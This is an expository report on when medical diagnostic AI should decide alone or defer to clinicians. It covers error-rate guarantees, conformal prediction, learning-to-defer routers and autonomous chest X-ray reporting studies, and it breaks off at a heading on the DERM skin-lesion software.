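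The software decided 323 of 412 scans and deferred the other 89. Senior specialists had reviewed every case in which the software disagreed with the original decision. The results below compare the software with the resulting reference standard. For the deferred scans, the errors are those the software would have made with a single cut-off.

| | Deferred | Decided by software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
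| Scans | 89 | 323 | 412 |
| Errors | 22 | 25 | 47 |
| Error rate | 24.7% | 7.7% | 11.4% |
| Missed injections | 14 of 39 | 20 of 119 | 34 of 158 |

Rothaus and colleagues report that 36 of 61 errors were inside the zone. However, that count covers all 429 scans in the study, including 17 that they excluded from the zone analysis because something other than disease activity, such as a refusal of treatment, had affected the decision. Among the other 412 scans, 22 of 47 errors were inside the zone.

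The error rate was three times as high inside the zone as outside it, so the score did identify harder cases. But sensitivity outside the zone was only 83.2%. Most of the missed injections had scores below 33, and for these the software would have recommended waiting, with no review of that recommendation. Many of the errors involved small amounts of fluid that the software underrated. Two of the published examples had scores of 18 and 21, so a slightly wider zone would not have caught them.

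The software's overall accuracy outside the zone was 92.3%, close to specialists' 93.2% in routine care. This comparison favours the software because the specialists' figure includes the difficult scans. Of the 219 scans for which the software recommended waiting, 9.1% needed an injection.

The limits of 20% and 80% were not calculated by weighing errors against extra readings. By the formula above, with a clinician who detects 90% of active disease, a 20% cut-off implies that a missed injection is no worse than about six readings. That might be defensible if the patient returns soon, but not for cancer. Rothaus and colleagues also set the limits using the same scans on which they tested them. They call the analysis exploratory and say that the software should support clinicians, not replace them.

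### How many clean cases a guarantee needs

The upper limit on an error rate is easiest to calculate when a test finds no errors at all. Suppose the software has cleared *n* test cases, and experts have checked them all and found none wrong. If the true error rate were *q*, the probability of such a clean result would be (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 or more with 95% confidence, a hospital needs

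0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ log 0.05/log 0.999 ≈ 3,000.

The hospital therefore needs about 3,000 cleared cases with no errors. If the experts find one error, it needs about 4,700 cases, and if they find two, about 6,300. At 30% coverage, collecting 3,000 cleared cases takes 10,000 test cases. Somebody must also confirm that each cleared patient was healthy, which may require another test or months of follow-up.

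Good software can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of clearing 3,000 cases without an error. Even at 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%.

To show that the software wrongly clears fewer than 1% of patients with disease, a hospital needs to test it on 299 such patients without a miss. In a screening programme where 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, finding that many cases takes about 50,000 mammograms.

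Testing several thresholds increases the number of cases needed. A hospital that tests 26 thresholds and keeps one that passes may have picked one that passed by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% risk of a false guarantee by 26. To guarantee an error rate below 1 in 1,000, the hospital then needs about 6,250 cases without an error at the threshold it chooses.

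Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues, in *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, used bounds of this kind to set two cut-offs for head CT scans, calibrated on 3,000 scans from Massachusetts General Hospital. They wanted at least 90% of the scans labelled abnormal to contain a major abnormality, and at least 95% of those labelled normal to be free of one. The software met both targets on other scans from the same collection and abstained on 14% of them. A single cut-off with the same accuracy for normal scans would have produced 233 false alarms instead of 8.

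The guarantee for normal scans failed on a second set of 827 scans, which a senior neuroradiologist had labelled carefully. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute this to the calibration labels, which came from ordinary radiology reports and missed more abnormalities than the neuroradiologist's labels did. The bound limited disagreement with those reports, which were sometimes wrong. The system was meant to help prioritise urgent scans, and its 95% target is far too loose for software that closes cases alone, because it allows a major abnormality in one of every 20 cleared scans.

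### The Mayo Clinic's trust score

Yu and colleagues tested whether software should need less confidence to act when it explains itself well. By acting, they mean giving a recommendation without case-by-case review within a supervised workflow. Their main model used records from the first 24 hours of intensive care to predict whether a patient would stay longer than 72 hours. Each prediction received a trust score:

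*T* = 0.60*C* + 0.24*E* + 0.16*S*

Here *C* is the calibrated confidence, *E* a computed measure of explanation quality and *S* a measure of agreement with clinical guidelines. The required score fell from 0.7 to 0.5 as *E* rose from 0 to 1. Combining the two formulas gives a single condition for acting:

0.60*C* + 0.44*E* + 0.16*S* ≥ 0.70

In practice, only confidence made a difference, because *E* and *S* hardly varied between patients. A one-standard-deviation difference in confidence changed the left-hand side by 0.068, compared with 0.005 for explanation quality and less than 0.001 for guideline agreement. At the same coverage, a rule based on confidence alone made the same decision as the full rule for 99.4% of 1,000 test patients. Yu and colleagues' search for the best weights gave all the weight to confidence. The two rules also agreed completely in 18 further combinations of model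 and data, but they could not have disagreed there, because *E* and *S* were the same for every patient of a given model.

Three physicians rated 50 explanations, and their ratings had no clear relation to *E*. Explanations may still be useful for finding errors, because these explanations contained mistakes, such as describing a normal temperature as a fever.

The second part of the study is more useful for setting thresholds. Yu and colleagues compared the trust score with a threshold on confidence that carried a guarantee. They took 26 possible thresholds, tested each on 500 calibration patients with the Bonferroni correction, and chose the lowest one that passed. They repeated this for 1,000 random splits of the data:

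| Rule | Error limit | Average share of predictions deployed | Error rate among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust score, default settings | None | 76.5% | 18.4% |
| Certified threshold | 20% | 15.0% | 13.3% |
| Certified threshold | 15% | 0.7% | 12.1% |
| Certified threshold | 10% | Almost none | Not measurable |

The default rule's error rate was below 20%, but a threshold with similar coverage would usually have failed the test. With 380 accepted calibration patients, a threshold passes only if there are no more than about 53 errors (14%), because a true error rate above 20% could appear lower in the sample by chance.

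The results also varied widely around the 15% average. In half of the splits, no threshold passed and the software could not act at all, while in the other half it handled about 30% of predictions on average. How much the hospital could automate therefore depended heavily on which 500 patients were in the calibration sample. A larger sample would reduce this dependence and allow more automation.

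Models that predicted death in hospital did much better, meeting a 10% error limit while deploying 86–97% of their predictions. But that limit was not demanding, because only about 9% to 11% of the patients died, and a program that predicted survival for everyone would have had an error rate close to 10%. A death the model failed to predict and a false alarm also count equally toward the limit. A hospital that cares mainly about unpredicted deaths would need a separate limit for them.

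### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction gives each patient a set of possible diagnoses instead of one. The most common version works as follows:

1. Experts label *n* calibration cases that the model did not see in training.
2. For each case, the developers calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high value means that the model did badly.
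3. They sort these values from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*n* + 1) × 0.95, rounded up. With 99 cases, this is the 95th.
4. For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than that value.

If the 95th value is 0.9, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 10%. For a patient with probabilities of 0.97 for "normal" and 0.03 for "abnormal", the set contains only "normal", while for a patient with 0.7 and 0.3 it contains both. If new patients resemble the calibration cases, the set will contain the true diagnosis at least 95% of the time on average. This is true even of a poor model, which produces larger sets.

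Jessica (2024), in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, notes that prediction sets resemble the lists of possible diagnoses that doctors already use. A system can also defer whenever the set contains more than one diagnosis. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* treats a set with both subtypes of lung cancer as an abstention. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* suggests another test when the set contains both answers, and warns that calibration must treat each patient, not each cough, as one data point, because several coughs from one person are not independent.

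The 95% guarantee covers all patients, but a hospital needs to know the error rate among those whose cases the software closes. Suppose 100 patients receive sets and 60 of the sets contain a single answer. The guarantee allows five errors. If there are only two possible answers, a set that contains both cannot be wrong, so all five errors fall among the 60 single answers, an error rate of 5/60, or 8.3%.

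The error rate can be even higher among sick patients. If 10 of the 100 patients have disease and all five errors are false "normal" results, the software misses half of the sick patients while the 95% guarantee still holds. Developers can prevent this by calibrating each diagnosis separately, but this requires enough calibration cases of each disease.

Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* describes a model that examined slides of brain tumours for a mutation that affects diagnosis. With standard conformal prediction and a 5% error limit, 9.6% of the patients selected as having the mutation did not have it. With the lab's own method, StratCP, the rate was 4.6%. StratCP first selects patients for action in a way that limits the expected share of errors among them. It then builds prediction sets for the remaining patients using only calibration cases that it would also have deferred, because deferred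 patients are harder to diagnose than average and a guarantee for patients overall may not hold for them.

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, point out that the guarantee holds only on average over many possible calibration samples, whereas a hospital usually calibrates once and then treats many patients. They tested this on images of colon tissue with a target of 90%. With 10 calibration cases, 19% of the calibration samples produced prediction sets that contained the true answer less than 85% of the time. With 200 cases, this shortfall disappeared.

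The 19% arises because, with 10 cases and a target of 90%, the method has to use the highest of the 10 values as its cut-off. Coverage falls below 85% if all 10 values come from the lowest 85% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. Guarantees for a single calibration sample exist, but Kladny and colleagues found them informative only with very large samples. All these guarantees can also fail in new populations. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, for example, prediction sets for pancreatic cancer patients from another cohort reached about 85% coverage against a target of 95%.

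A more practical problem is that clinicians may learn little from large prediction sets. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets with labels from several experts and found that the sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control replaces the question of whether a set contains the true diagnosis with any loss that the hospital chooses, within certain conditions. According to *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025), it limits the expected loss directly. For software that clears cases, the loss could be 1 when it clears a sick patient and 0 otherwise. The hospital then picks the lowest confidence threshold at which

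(number of wrong clearances + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*,

where *n* is the number of calibration cases and *α* is the limit. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next patient is an error.

With 1,000 calibration cases and a limit of 0.5%, the rule permits four wrong clearances. The limit applies to all cases, including those that clinicians read. If the software clears 300 of the 1,000 cases and makes four errors, its error rate among cleared cases is 1.3%, more than twice the limit. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) explains that an error rate among accepted cases is harder to control because its denominator, the number of accepted cases, is also random.

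Newer methods address that rate directly. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* first chooses which cases to accept, then limits the risk among them. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) extends the idea to errors of different sizes, such as the gap between a predicted and an actual health outcome.

### Limits on harmful actions

A set of possible diagnoses can include the right one and still lead to a harmful decision. For example, the software might list both melanoma and a harmless mole for a patient who has melanoma, then recommend routine follow-up. Li and Yu therefore limit the share of severely ill patients who receive a harmful recommendation. They build a family of decision rules on one part of the data, then test the rules' coverage and harm on two other parts, correcting for the number of rules.

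The tests require many severe cases even if the software makes no mistakes:

| Images | Severe cases available | Needed for a 1% limit | Needed for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 and other lung disease | 366 | 1,233 | 242 |
| Skin lesions | 344 | 1,015 | 199 |
| Retinal photographs | 65 | 918 | 180 |

Li and Yu could certify a 5% limit for the X-rays and the skin lesions, but not a 1% limit for any type of image. For the retinal photographs, the chosen rule made no harmful recommendation in any of the 65 severe cases, yet the upper bound on its error rate was 13.2%. Testing many rules at once greatly increased the number of cases needed. With only one candidate rule for the X-rays, a 1% limit required 459 cases instead of 1,233, but that was still more than they had. Choosing a single rule in advance also risks discarding a better one.

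When a rule fails the test, Li and Yu's software can still report the rule's observed error rate, but without a guarantee. It makes no claims about particular diseases that lack enough evidence, such as squamous-cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. The 5% limit for severe skin lesions as a whole depended mostly on 302 melanomas. The software made no harmful recommendations for the 42 squamous-cell carcinomas, but with so few cases, the upper bound on the rate of harmful recommendations for that cancer was 21.6%. Without any correction for multiple tests, the bound would still have been 6.9%, and a 5% limit would have required at least 59 cases.

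## Deferral rules that account for the clinician's accuracy

A threshold on the software's confidence ignores how well the clinician would do on the same case. Suppose a calibrated system decides a case alone when its confidence is at least 0.90 and defers the rest. It defers cases scored 0.85, although the clinician would be right on only 75% of them, and keeps cases scored 0.95, although the clinician would be right on 99% of them. Over 100 cases of each kind, the clinician makes 25 errors and the software makes 5. If they swapped cases, the software would make 15 errors and the clinician 1, so the total would fall from 30 to 16 without the clinician reading any more cases.

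A better rule compares the two chances of being right. Let *q* be the software's chance, *h* the clinician's chance on the same case, and *c* the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of an error. The system should defer when

*h* − *q* > *c*.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that comparing *h* with *q* gives the fewest errors when reviews carry no penalty, and note that a penalty is easy to add. If *h* were the same for every case, the rule would reduce to a single confidence threshold. With *h* = 0.92 and a review penalty of *c* = 0.02, for example, the software would defer whenever its confidence was below 0.90. A single threshold goes wrong because clinicians also find some cases harder than others and may know things about the patient that the software does not.

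### Training a predictor and a router together

Learning-to-defer methods estimate the clinician's accuracy from data and use it to assign cases. Each method has a predictor that makes the diagnosis and a router that decides whether the predictor or the clinician answers. Each training example needs the case, the true diagnosis and the clinician's answer.

Mozannar and Sontag train both parts as one network, which has an extra output for "defer" next to its outputs for the diagnoses:

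1. A softmax turns all the outputs, including "defer", into shares.
2. For each training case, the training raises the share of the true diagnosis.
3. If the clinician answered that case correctly, the training also raises the share of "defer".
4. In use, the system follows whichever output has the largest share.

The quantity that training minimises is

−log *s*(true diagnosis) − [clinician right] × log *s*(defer),

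where *s* is a share and the bracket is 1 if the clinician was right and 0 otherwise. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the share of the leading diagnosis settles at *q*/(1 + *h*) and the share of "defer" at *h*/(1 + *h*). For the first case above, these are 0.49 and 0.43, so the software answers. For the second they are 0.48 and 0.50, so the clinician does.

Mozannar and Sontag show why a predictor that is too simple to learn everything may need to be trained together with the router. The simpler method, which trains the predictor first and then compares it with a second model that estimates the clinician's accuracy, can fail in this case. In their example, the clinician is always right about the larger of two groups of patients, and the predictor can only separate sick from healthy with a straight line. A predictor trained alone tries to fit both groups and ends up with a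 line that suits neither. Training it with the router lets it leave the larger group to the clinician and fit the smaller one. However, it may then be poor at the cases it learned to leave to the clinician, so a hospital could not fall back on it when clinicians are absent.

Hospitals can seldom retrain commercial diagnostic software. They can still train a separate router to divide cases between the software and clinicians, but they need records of clinicians' answers, and suitable records are scarce. A radiologist's report is often the only record of what a scan showed, so checking its accuracy requires an independent answer from a biopsy, another test or a panel of experts. Researchers have therefore often simulated the clinicians, as Mozannar and Sontag did for chest X-rays. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) proposes choosing which cases to show people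 so that training needs as few human answers as possible.

### CoDoC

CoDoC was an early attempt to build a router for existing medical products using real readings. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, describe a small program trained on the diagnostic software's score, the clinician's reading and the true diagnosis for each past case, without the image itself. According to DeepMind's *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, training typically requires a few hundred cases.

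CoDoC estimates how accurate the software and the clinician each are at every score, then defers in the ranges where the clinician does better. These invented figures for 1,000 past cases show the idea:

| Software's score for disease | Cases | Software right | Clinician right | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 600 | 594 | 580 | Software |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 250 | 160 | 205 | Clinician |
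| Above 0.7 | 150 | 138 | 129 | Software |
| Total | 1,000 | 892 | 914 | |

Following the last column gives 594 + 205 + 138 = 937 right answers, more than either would get alone. CoDoC uses smooth curves instead of fixed bands, and a setting determines how much a missed disease counts relative to a false alarm. The smoothing helps when data are scarce, because many cut-offs may fit the past cases equally well. In a small American dataset with 26 cancers for tuning, CoDoC did better on new cases than a direct search for the best cut-offs. With large datasets, the two methods gave nearly identical results.

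The main test used past mammograms from 25,856 women in the English screening programme, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. Two people had read each mammogram, with a third opinion if necessary.

| Arrangement | Cancers flagged | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
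| CoDoC with one reader, set to reduce false alarms | 64.4% | 96.5% |

The first CoDoC arrangement would have spared about 200 healthy women a recall and cut the readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false alarms, though the percentages in the table give about 20%. DeepMind says CoDoC achieved this "without missing any true positives". That can only mean that CoDoC missed no more cancers than double reading did, because both methods missed about a third of them. Some of those missed cancers may not have been visible at screening.

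The second CoDoC arrangement would have found about 14 more cancers but also raised about 250 more false alarms. The third used only 15% of one reader's time, and Dvijotham and colleagues describe it as more accurate than double reading, but it would have flagged about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers. Their statistical test counted a result as no worse if it fell short by less than five percentage points, or about 20 cancers here.

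In a second American test, with another developer's software, the share of healthy women cleared rose from 84.5% to 90.9% and the number of readings halved. Sensitivity stayed at 96.7%, but only about 30 of the women had cancer.

The tuberculosis results are useful because CoDoC did not help every product. Nearly 24,000 people at screening centres in Dhaka had both a chest X-ray and a sputum test, and five commercial products scored the X-rays. For three products, CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points over the software alone, and required one human reading for every three or four people. It did not improve the other two. Dvijotham and colleagues then let CoDoC use up to ten separate score ranges and choose them on the test data itself, which gave it an unfair advantage. The two products still gained almost nothing, so no rule based on their scores alone could have helped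 much. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

### A later test with real radiologists

Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, looked for public data on which to test learning to defer and found one suitable collection, with 324 chest X-rays. Up to ten radiologists had read each image, with and without help from AI. Different radiologists had read different images, so Sun and colleagues pooled their answers into a single imaginary reader. Accuracy here is the share of right answers about individual findings, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart:

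| Who answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologist alone | 91.9% |
| Radiologist with AI help | 92.3% |
| Router choosing between AI and radiologist | 92.0% |
| Router that can also choose a radiologist with AI help | 97.5% |

The ordinary router was no better than AI alone, and Sun and colleagues suspect it had too little data to learn from. The router with the third option did much better while deferring 38% of decisions. It was just as accurate when given only the name of the finding, without the image or the AI's score. It had therefore learned something close to a fixed list of which findings to give to whom, which a hospital could write by hand. The list might not suit other radiologists, because pooling hid the differences between individuals.

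Sun and colleagues repeated the test on two larger collections, where the three-way router again did best. But those collections contain no readings made with AI help, so the researchers simulated them.

### Several readers with limited time

A hospital's clinicians differ in skill, cost and availability. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) covers deferral to clinicians who were not in the training data of the router, the component that decides who handles each case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) trains the predictor and router separately because data are limited.

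*MPD2-Router* (Zhan, 2026) describes a router for photographs of the retina that may show glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve. One part decides whether to defer, and another chooses among up to 12 readers. The router uses the AI's output, the quality of the image, how unfamiliar the image is, and measurements of the optic nerve. In training, the penalty is 2 for a missed glaucoma and 1.5 for a false alarm, and each reader has a set penalty for being consulted. Other penalties apply when the router defers too often or sends everything to the same reader.

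On 899 test images, the router deferred 43.7% of cases and raised accuracy from 75.5% to 96.0%. The counts behind the percentages look less favourable:

| | AI alone | With the router |
|---|---|---|
| Missed glaucoma, of 133 patients | 9 | 15 |
| False alarms, of 766 people without it | 211 | 21 |

Compared with AI alone, the router avoided 190 false alarms but missed six more patients. That trade is worthwhile under Zhan's weights for the two errors. If a missed glaucoma were worse than about 32 false alarms, AI alone would have been better than the router, even before counting the readers' time. A router trained with that weighting would presumably have deferred differently.

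Routers can also overload a good reader. One of the older methods in Zhan's comparison sent 88% of its deferred cases to a single person, whereas Zhan's router sent at most 25% to any one person. Removing the two penalties that spread the work hardly changed accuracy, so spreading it did little to reduce accuracy.

Zhan also trained the router with different limits on the average share of cases it could defer:

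| Limit | Share deferred in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20.1% | 89.7% |
| 30% | 23.6% | 91.3% |
| 40% | 34.2% | 94.2% |
| 50% | 41.7% | 94.3% |
| 70% | 47.7% | 94.7% |

Most of the benefit came from the first third of cases. But a limit on readers' average workload does not protect them from a surge when the mix of patients changes. In the main test, the router deferred 24.5% of images from the Chinese collection used to train the AI and 79.8% of those from a Singaporean collection, where the AI alone was right only 49.1% of the time. A clinic staffed for the first rate would have had about three times as many cases to read as it expected.

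If no reader is available, Zhan's router keeps the AI's answer. A staff shortage would therefore make the system more autonomous, including in the cases where its confidence is lowest. A safer design would hold those cases until a reader was available.

Also, only 336 of the 899 test images had real diagnoses from individual ophthalmologists. For the Chinese images, Zhan simulated the readers' answers from measurements of the optic nerve and the true diagnosis, and ensured that a minimum number were right. For the Singaporean images, Zhan reused answers from similar photographs with the same true diagnosis. On the images with real answers, the router raised accuracy from 73.2% to 95.8%, but two older methods had slightly lower total costs.

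### Judging the software and clinicians as one system

A risk–coverage curve leaves out what happens after the software defers, so deferring every case often looks like the best policy. Konuk and colleagues' joint error rate avoids this by including the clinicians' mistakes. If the confidence score were random, the joint error rate would move in a straight line from the clinicians' rate to the software's as coverage rose. A useful score keeps the joint error rate below that line.

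In the ovarian ultrasound data, the best share of cases for doctors to read depended on the scoring method. It was 5% for one method and 40% for another. Temperature scaling was unremarkable on the usual measures but did best in combination with doctors, although that test included only 278 patients. At hospitals whose images were not used in training, the model lost its advantage over doctors, and the combination needed more human readings to do well.

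Konuk and colleagues could draw these curves because doctors had assessed every patient. Once a hospital switches on autonomous reporting, it no longer has clinicians' answers for the cases the software closes. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) shows that the hospital can still compare clinicians' results just below the confidence threshold with the software's results just above it, because those cases should be similar. Suppose the threshold is 0.90, and clinicians correctly diagnose 94% of cases scored just below it, while the software correctly diagnoses 91% of those just above. Clinicians are then probably about three percentage points more accurate than the software on cases near the threshold, so the hospital might raise it. The comparison cannot show how accurate clinicians would be on cases scored 0.99, and it requires the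 true diagnosis for some of the cases the software closed.

### Clinicians as they were in the old records

All these simulations assume that a clinician who receives a deferred case would give the answer in the old records or the one from a simulated reader. *DeferredSeg* (2026), which passes parts of an image to experts, likewise uses existing annotations in place of the corrections those experts would make. But the radiologists in the old records were reading an ordinary mix of cases and saw no software warning of low confidence. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that only prospective studies can measure the effect of the interaction between clinician and system, and Palomba and colleagues cite a study of wildlife photographs in which how people learned of a deferral affected the results.

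Clinicians' accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Its router learns how a reader's accuracy usually changes over the day and uses the reader's recent record of right and wrong answers, so that the software keeps more cases when the reader tires.

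In a test on chest X-rays, this raised the system's AUC from 0.792 to 0.836. The reader was simulated, and Mou and colleagues exaggerated the decline in accuracy to make the methods easier to compare. In a separate test on everyday photographs, the router did almost as well without any feedback on the reader's answers, because most of the benefit came from information about the usual pattern. Feedback is also available only on deferred cases, so a router that stops deferring to a tired reader cannot detect when that reader has recovered.

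A modest drop in clinicians' accuracy on deferred cases can cancel the benefit of routing. In the invented CoDoC example, combining CoDoC with clinicians gave 23 more correct answers than clinicians reading every case. Clinicians were right about 82% of the deferred cases in the old records. If that fell to 73% because they now saw only the difficult cases, the gain would disappear.

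## Chest X-rays and skin lesions closed without a clinician

ChestLink is allowed to report normal chest X-rays in Europe with no radiologist involved. DERM, a program from the London company Skin Analytics, already discharges NHS patients whose skin lesions it labels harmless. Researchers have tested both on tens of thousands of real cases, but the researchers counted misses in different ways and divided them by different totals, so the published miss rates must be recalculated before they can be compared.

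### ChestLink on past X-rays

Oxipit launched ChestLink in 2022 as the first product with European certification to analyse chest X-rays autonomously, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. Sectra completed its takeover of the company in April 2026 and continues to develop the software.

ChestLink writes a normal report only when its confidence is high and the patient is an adult who stood for the X-ray with the beam passing from back to front (Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues, 2022, *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings*). An X-ray taken in a hospital bed always goes to a radiologist. Oxipit tuned the software heavily towards catching abnormalities, which reduces the share of normal X-rays it can report. In tests on about a million X-rays, it reported between 10% and 55% of the normal ones, depending on the dataset.

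A range that wide is a good reason to introduce the software in stages, as Oxipit recommends. The first stage is a check on the hospital's own old X-rays, which shows how many of them the software would close and how often it would contradict the radiologists. Most published studies resemble this check.

The 2023 Danish study had the most careful reference standard. According to RSNA, two chest radiologists judged X-rays from 1,529 patients at four hospitals without seeing the software's answers, and a third settled disagreements. They classed 429 X-rays as normal. The software cleared 120 of those, or 28% of the normal X-rays and 7.8% of all X-rays. Among outpatients, it cleared 11.6% of all X-rays.

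The software had a sensitivity of 99.1%, so it also cleared about 10 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays. Nine of them showed minor changes, such as an extra rib or wear in the spine. The tenth showed the faint pneumonia that the hospital's own report also missed. Of the roughly 130 X-rays the software cleared, 10 (8%) therefore had some abnormality and one (0.8%) had a critical one.

Keski-Filppula and colleagues tested ChestLink on 9,579 X-rays from primary care in Oulu, Finland, where patients are less ill than in hospital. It cleared 1,701 of them (17.8%). They compared its answers with the original radiology reports, which a language program from Oxipit had sorted into normal and abnormal. The number of misses then shrank in stages:

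1. ChestLink had cleared 202 X-rays whose reports the language program labelled abnormal.
2. In 46 of these cases, the language program had misread the report.
3. Two radiologists re-examined the other 156 X-rays and judged the findings in 147 to be insignificant or mistaken. Many were healed rib fractures or slight thickening of the lining of the lung.

Nine misses remained: four slightly enlarged hearts, four faint opacities and one small collection of fluid. They make up 0.5% of the cleared X-rays and 0.2% of the 4,935 abnormal ones. Without the radiologists' second look, 9.2% of the cleared X-rays would have counted as misses.

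There are good clinical reasons for ignoring an old rib fracture. But both radiologists belonged to the research team, which also included an Oxipit employee. They re-examined only X-rays that ChestLink had cleared and the original report had called abnormal, so their review could lower the number of misses but was unlikely to raise it. They also counted findings visible only from the side as insignificant, because the version they tested could not read side views. No patient had a CT scan or follow-up to check the radiologists' judgments.

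The largest ChestLink evaluation comes from Birmingham. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* summarises a conference talk on 82,761 reports from inpatients and outpatients. Clinicians had considered 37,048 of the X-rays normal, and ChestLink classified 9,821 of those as normal (26.5%), or about 12% of all X-rays. It also classified as normal 426 X-rays that clinicians had reported as abnormal. The researchers judged 15 of these disagreements clinically significant, about 0.15% of the X-rays ChestLink classified as normal.

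Other programs have made worse mistakes. Keski-Filppula and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dyer and others in which 4 of 584 cleared X-rays had critical findings, including two lung masses. In *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023), a program cleared 20% of X-rays and was wrong about 36, none of which auditors considered clinically significant. The paper's error rate of 0.77% is a share of all the X-rays. About 4% of the X-rays the program cleared were abnormal.

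### What a looser threshold costs

A second Danish study measured how misses rise as software clears more X-rays without a clinician. According to RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), the researchers used X-rays from 1,961 patients, of which 1,231 showed something worth reporting and 730 did not. They tried several thresholds on software from Annalise, which now trades as Harrison.ai. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

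| Sensitivity at the threshold | Unremarkable X-rays cleared, of 730 | Abnormal X-rays cleared, of 1,231 | Abnormal share of those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | 1 | 0.6% |
| 98.0% | 385 | 25 | 6% |

Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one would spare radiologists from reading 206 more normal X-rays, but 24 more abnormal ones would also go unread, about one for every nine normal ones. Some of those 24 abnormalities would not matter to the patient, but the trade-off still looks less safe than a sensitivity of 98% suggests.

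The radiologists' original reports had also missed 158 of the 1,231 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 87.2%. When the researchers set the software to the same sensitivity, it missed the same number, but its misses were more serious on average. The counts in *Using AI to identify unremarkable chest radiographs for automatic reporting* imply that 78 of the software's misses called for some clinical action, compared with 58 of the radiologists'. Louis Plesner, who led the study, thinks this is because radiologists consider the patient's condition when they interpret an image. Software that matches a radiologist's sensitivity may therefore still do more harm. In this study, the software needed a sensitivity of 95.4% before its rate of critical misses fell to the radiologists' 1.1%.

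### The silent trial of Annalise's software

*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports on 12 months in which Annalise's software ran at five NHS hospital sites without affecting anyone's care. The software analysed 63,083 adult X-rays and classified 50,661 (80%) as abnormal and 12,422 (20%) as normal. Expert reviewers identified a clinically significant finding in 31 of the X-rays it had classified as normal. Most of these findings were subtle or lay behind other structures.

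Storey and colleagues give the rate of significant misses as 0.05%. Other denominators give other rates:

| Denominator | X-rays | The 31 misses as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All X-rays | 63,083 | 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 |
| X-rays with an abnormal report | About 29,600 | 0.10%, or 1 in 950 |
| X-rays the software called normal | 12,422 | 0.25%, or 1 in 400 |

The last figure is the relevant one for a patient whose X-ray the software has just cleared. The denominator of the 0.05% overall rate includes more than 50,000 X-rays that the software would have left to a radiologist, and those patients were never at risk from a wrong automatic report. If the five sites had sent another 63,083 X-rays through the software, all obviously abnormal, the overall rate would have halved while the risk to a cleared patient stayed the same.

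A hospital manager can still use the overall figure: sites of this size should expect about 31 such errors a year between them. That count could have been somewhat different by chance, and its 95% interval runs from about 21 to 44, so the risk to a cleared patient could be anywhere from 1 in 590 to 1 in 280.

A language program sorted the 63,083 reports into normal and abnormal because there were too many to reread, and it mislabelled some. The X-ray software and the reports agreed that 18.5% of all X-rays were normal, which leaves roughly 750 that the software called normal but whose reports were labelled abnormal. Reviewers found that 412 of these, more than half, were labelling errors and not misses by the software. The published negative predictive value of 94% is therefore too low. Counting those 412 as correct would raise it to about 97%.

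Labelling errors can also hide misses. If the language program labels an abnormal report as normal and the diagnostic software clears the X-ray, the two appear to agree, so the case is left out of a review of disagreements. Keski-Filppula and colleagues checked for this by reading all 1,499 reports that agreed with ChestLink. They found eight mislabelled ones, all with insignificant findings. At the same rate, about 60 reports would be mislabelled among the agreed normal X-rays in the NHS trial. A tumour that both the radiologist and the software overlooked would also count as agreement. The true number of significant misses could therefore be higher than 31.

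Storey and colleagues propose a cautious use for these results, in which radiologists would still read the apparently normal X-rays, but later than the others. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a version of Annalise's triage software that can detect up to 124 findings and lets each site choose in advance which of them give an X-ray priority.

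### What DERM may discharge

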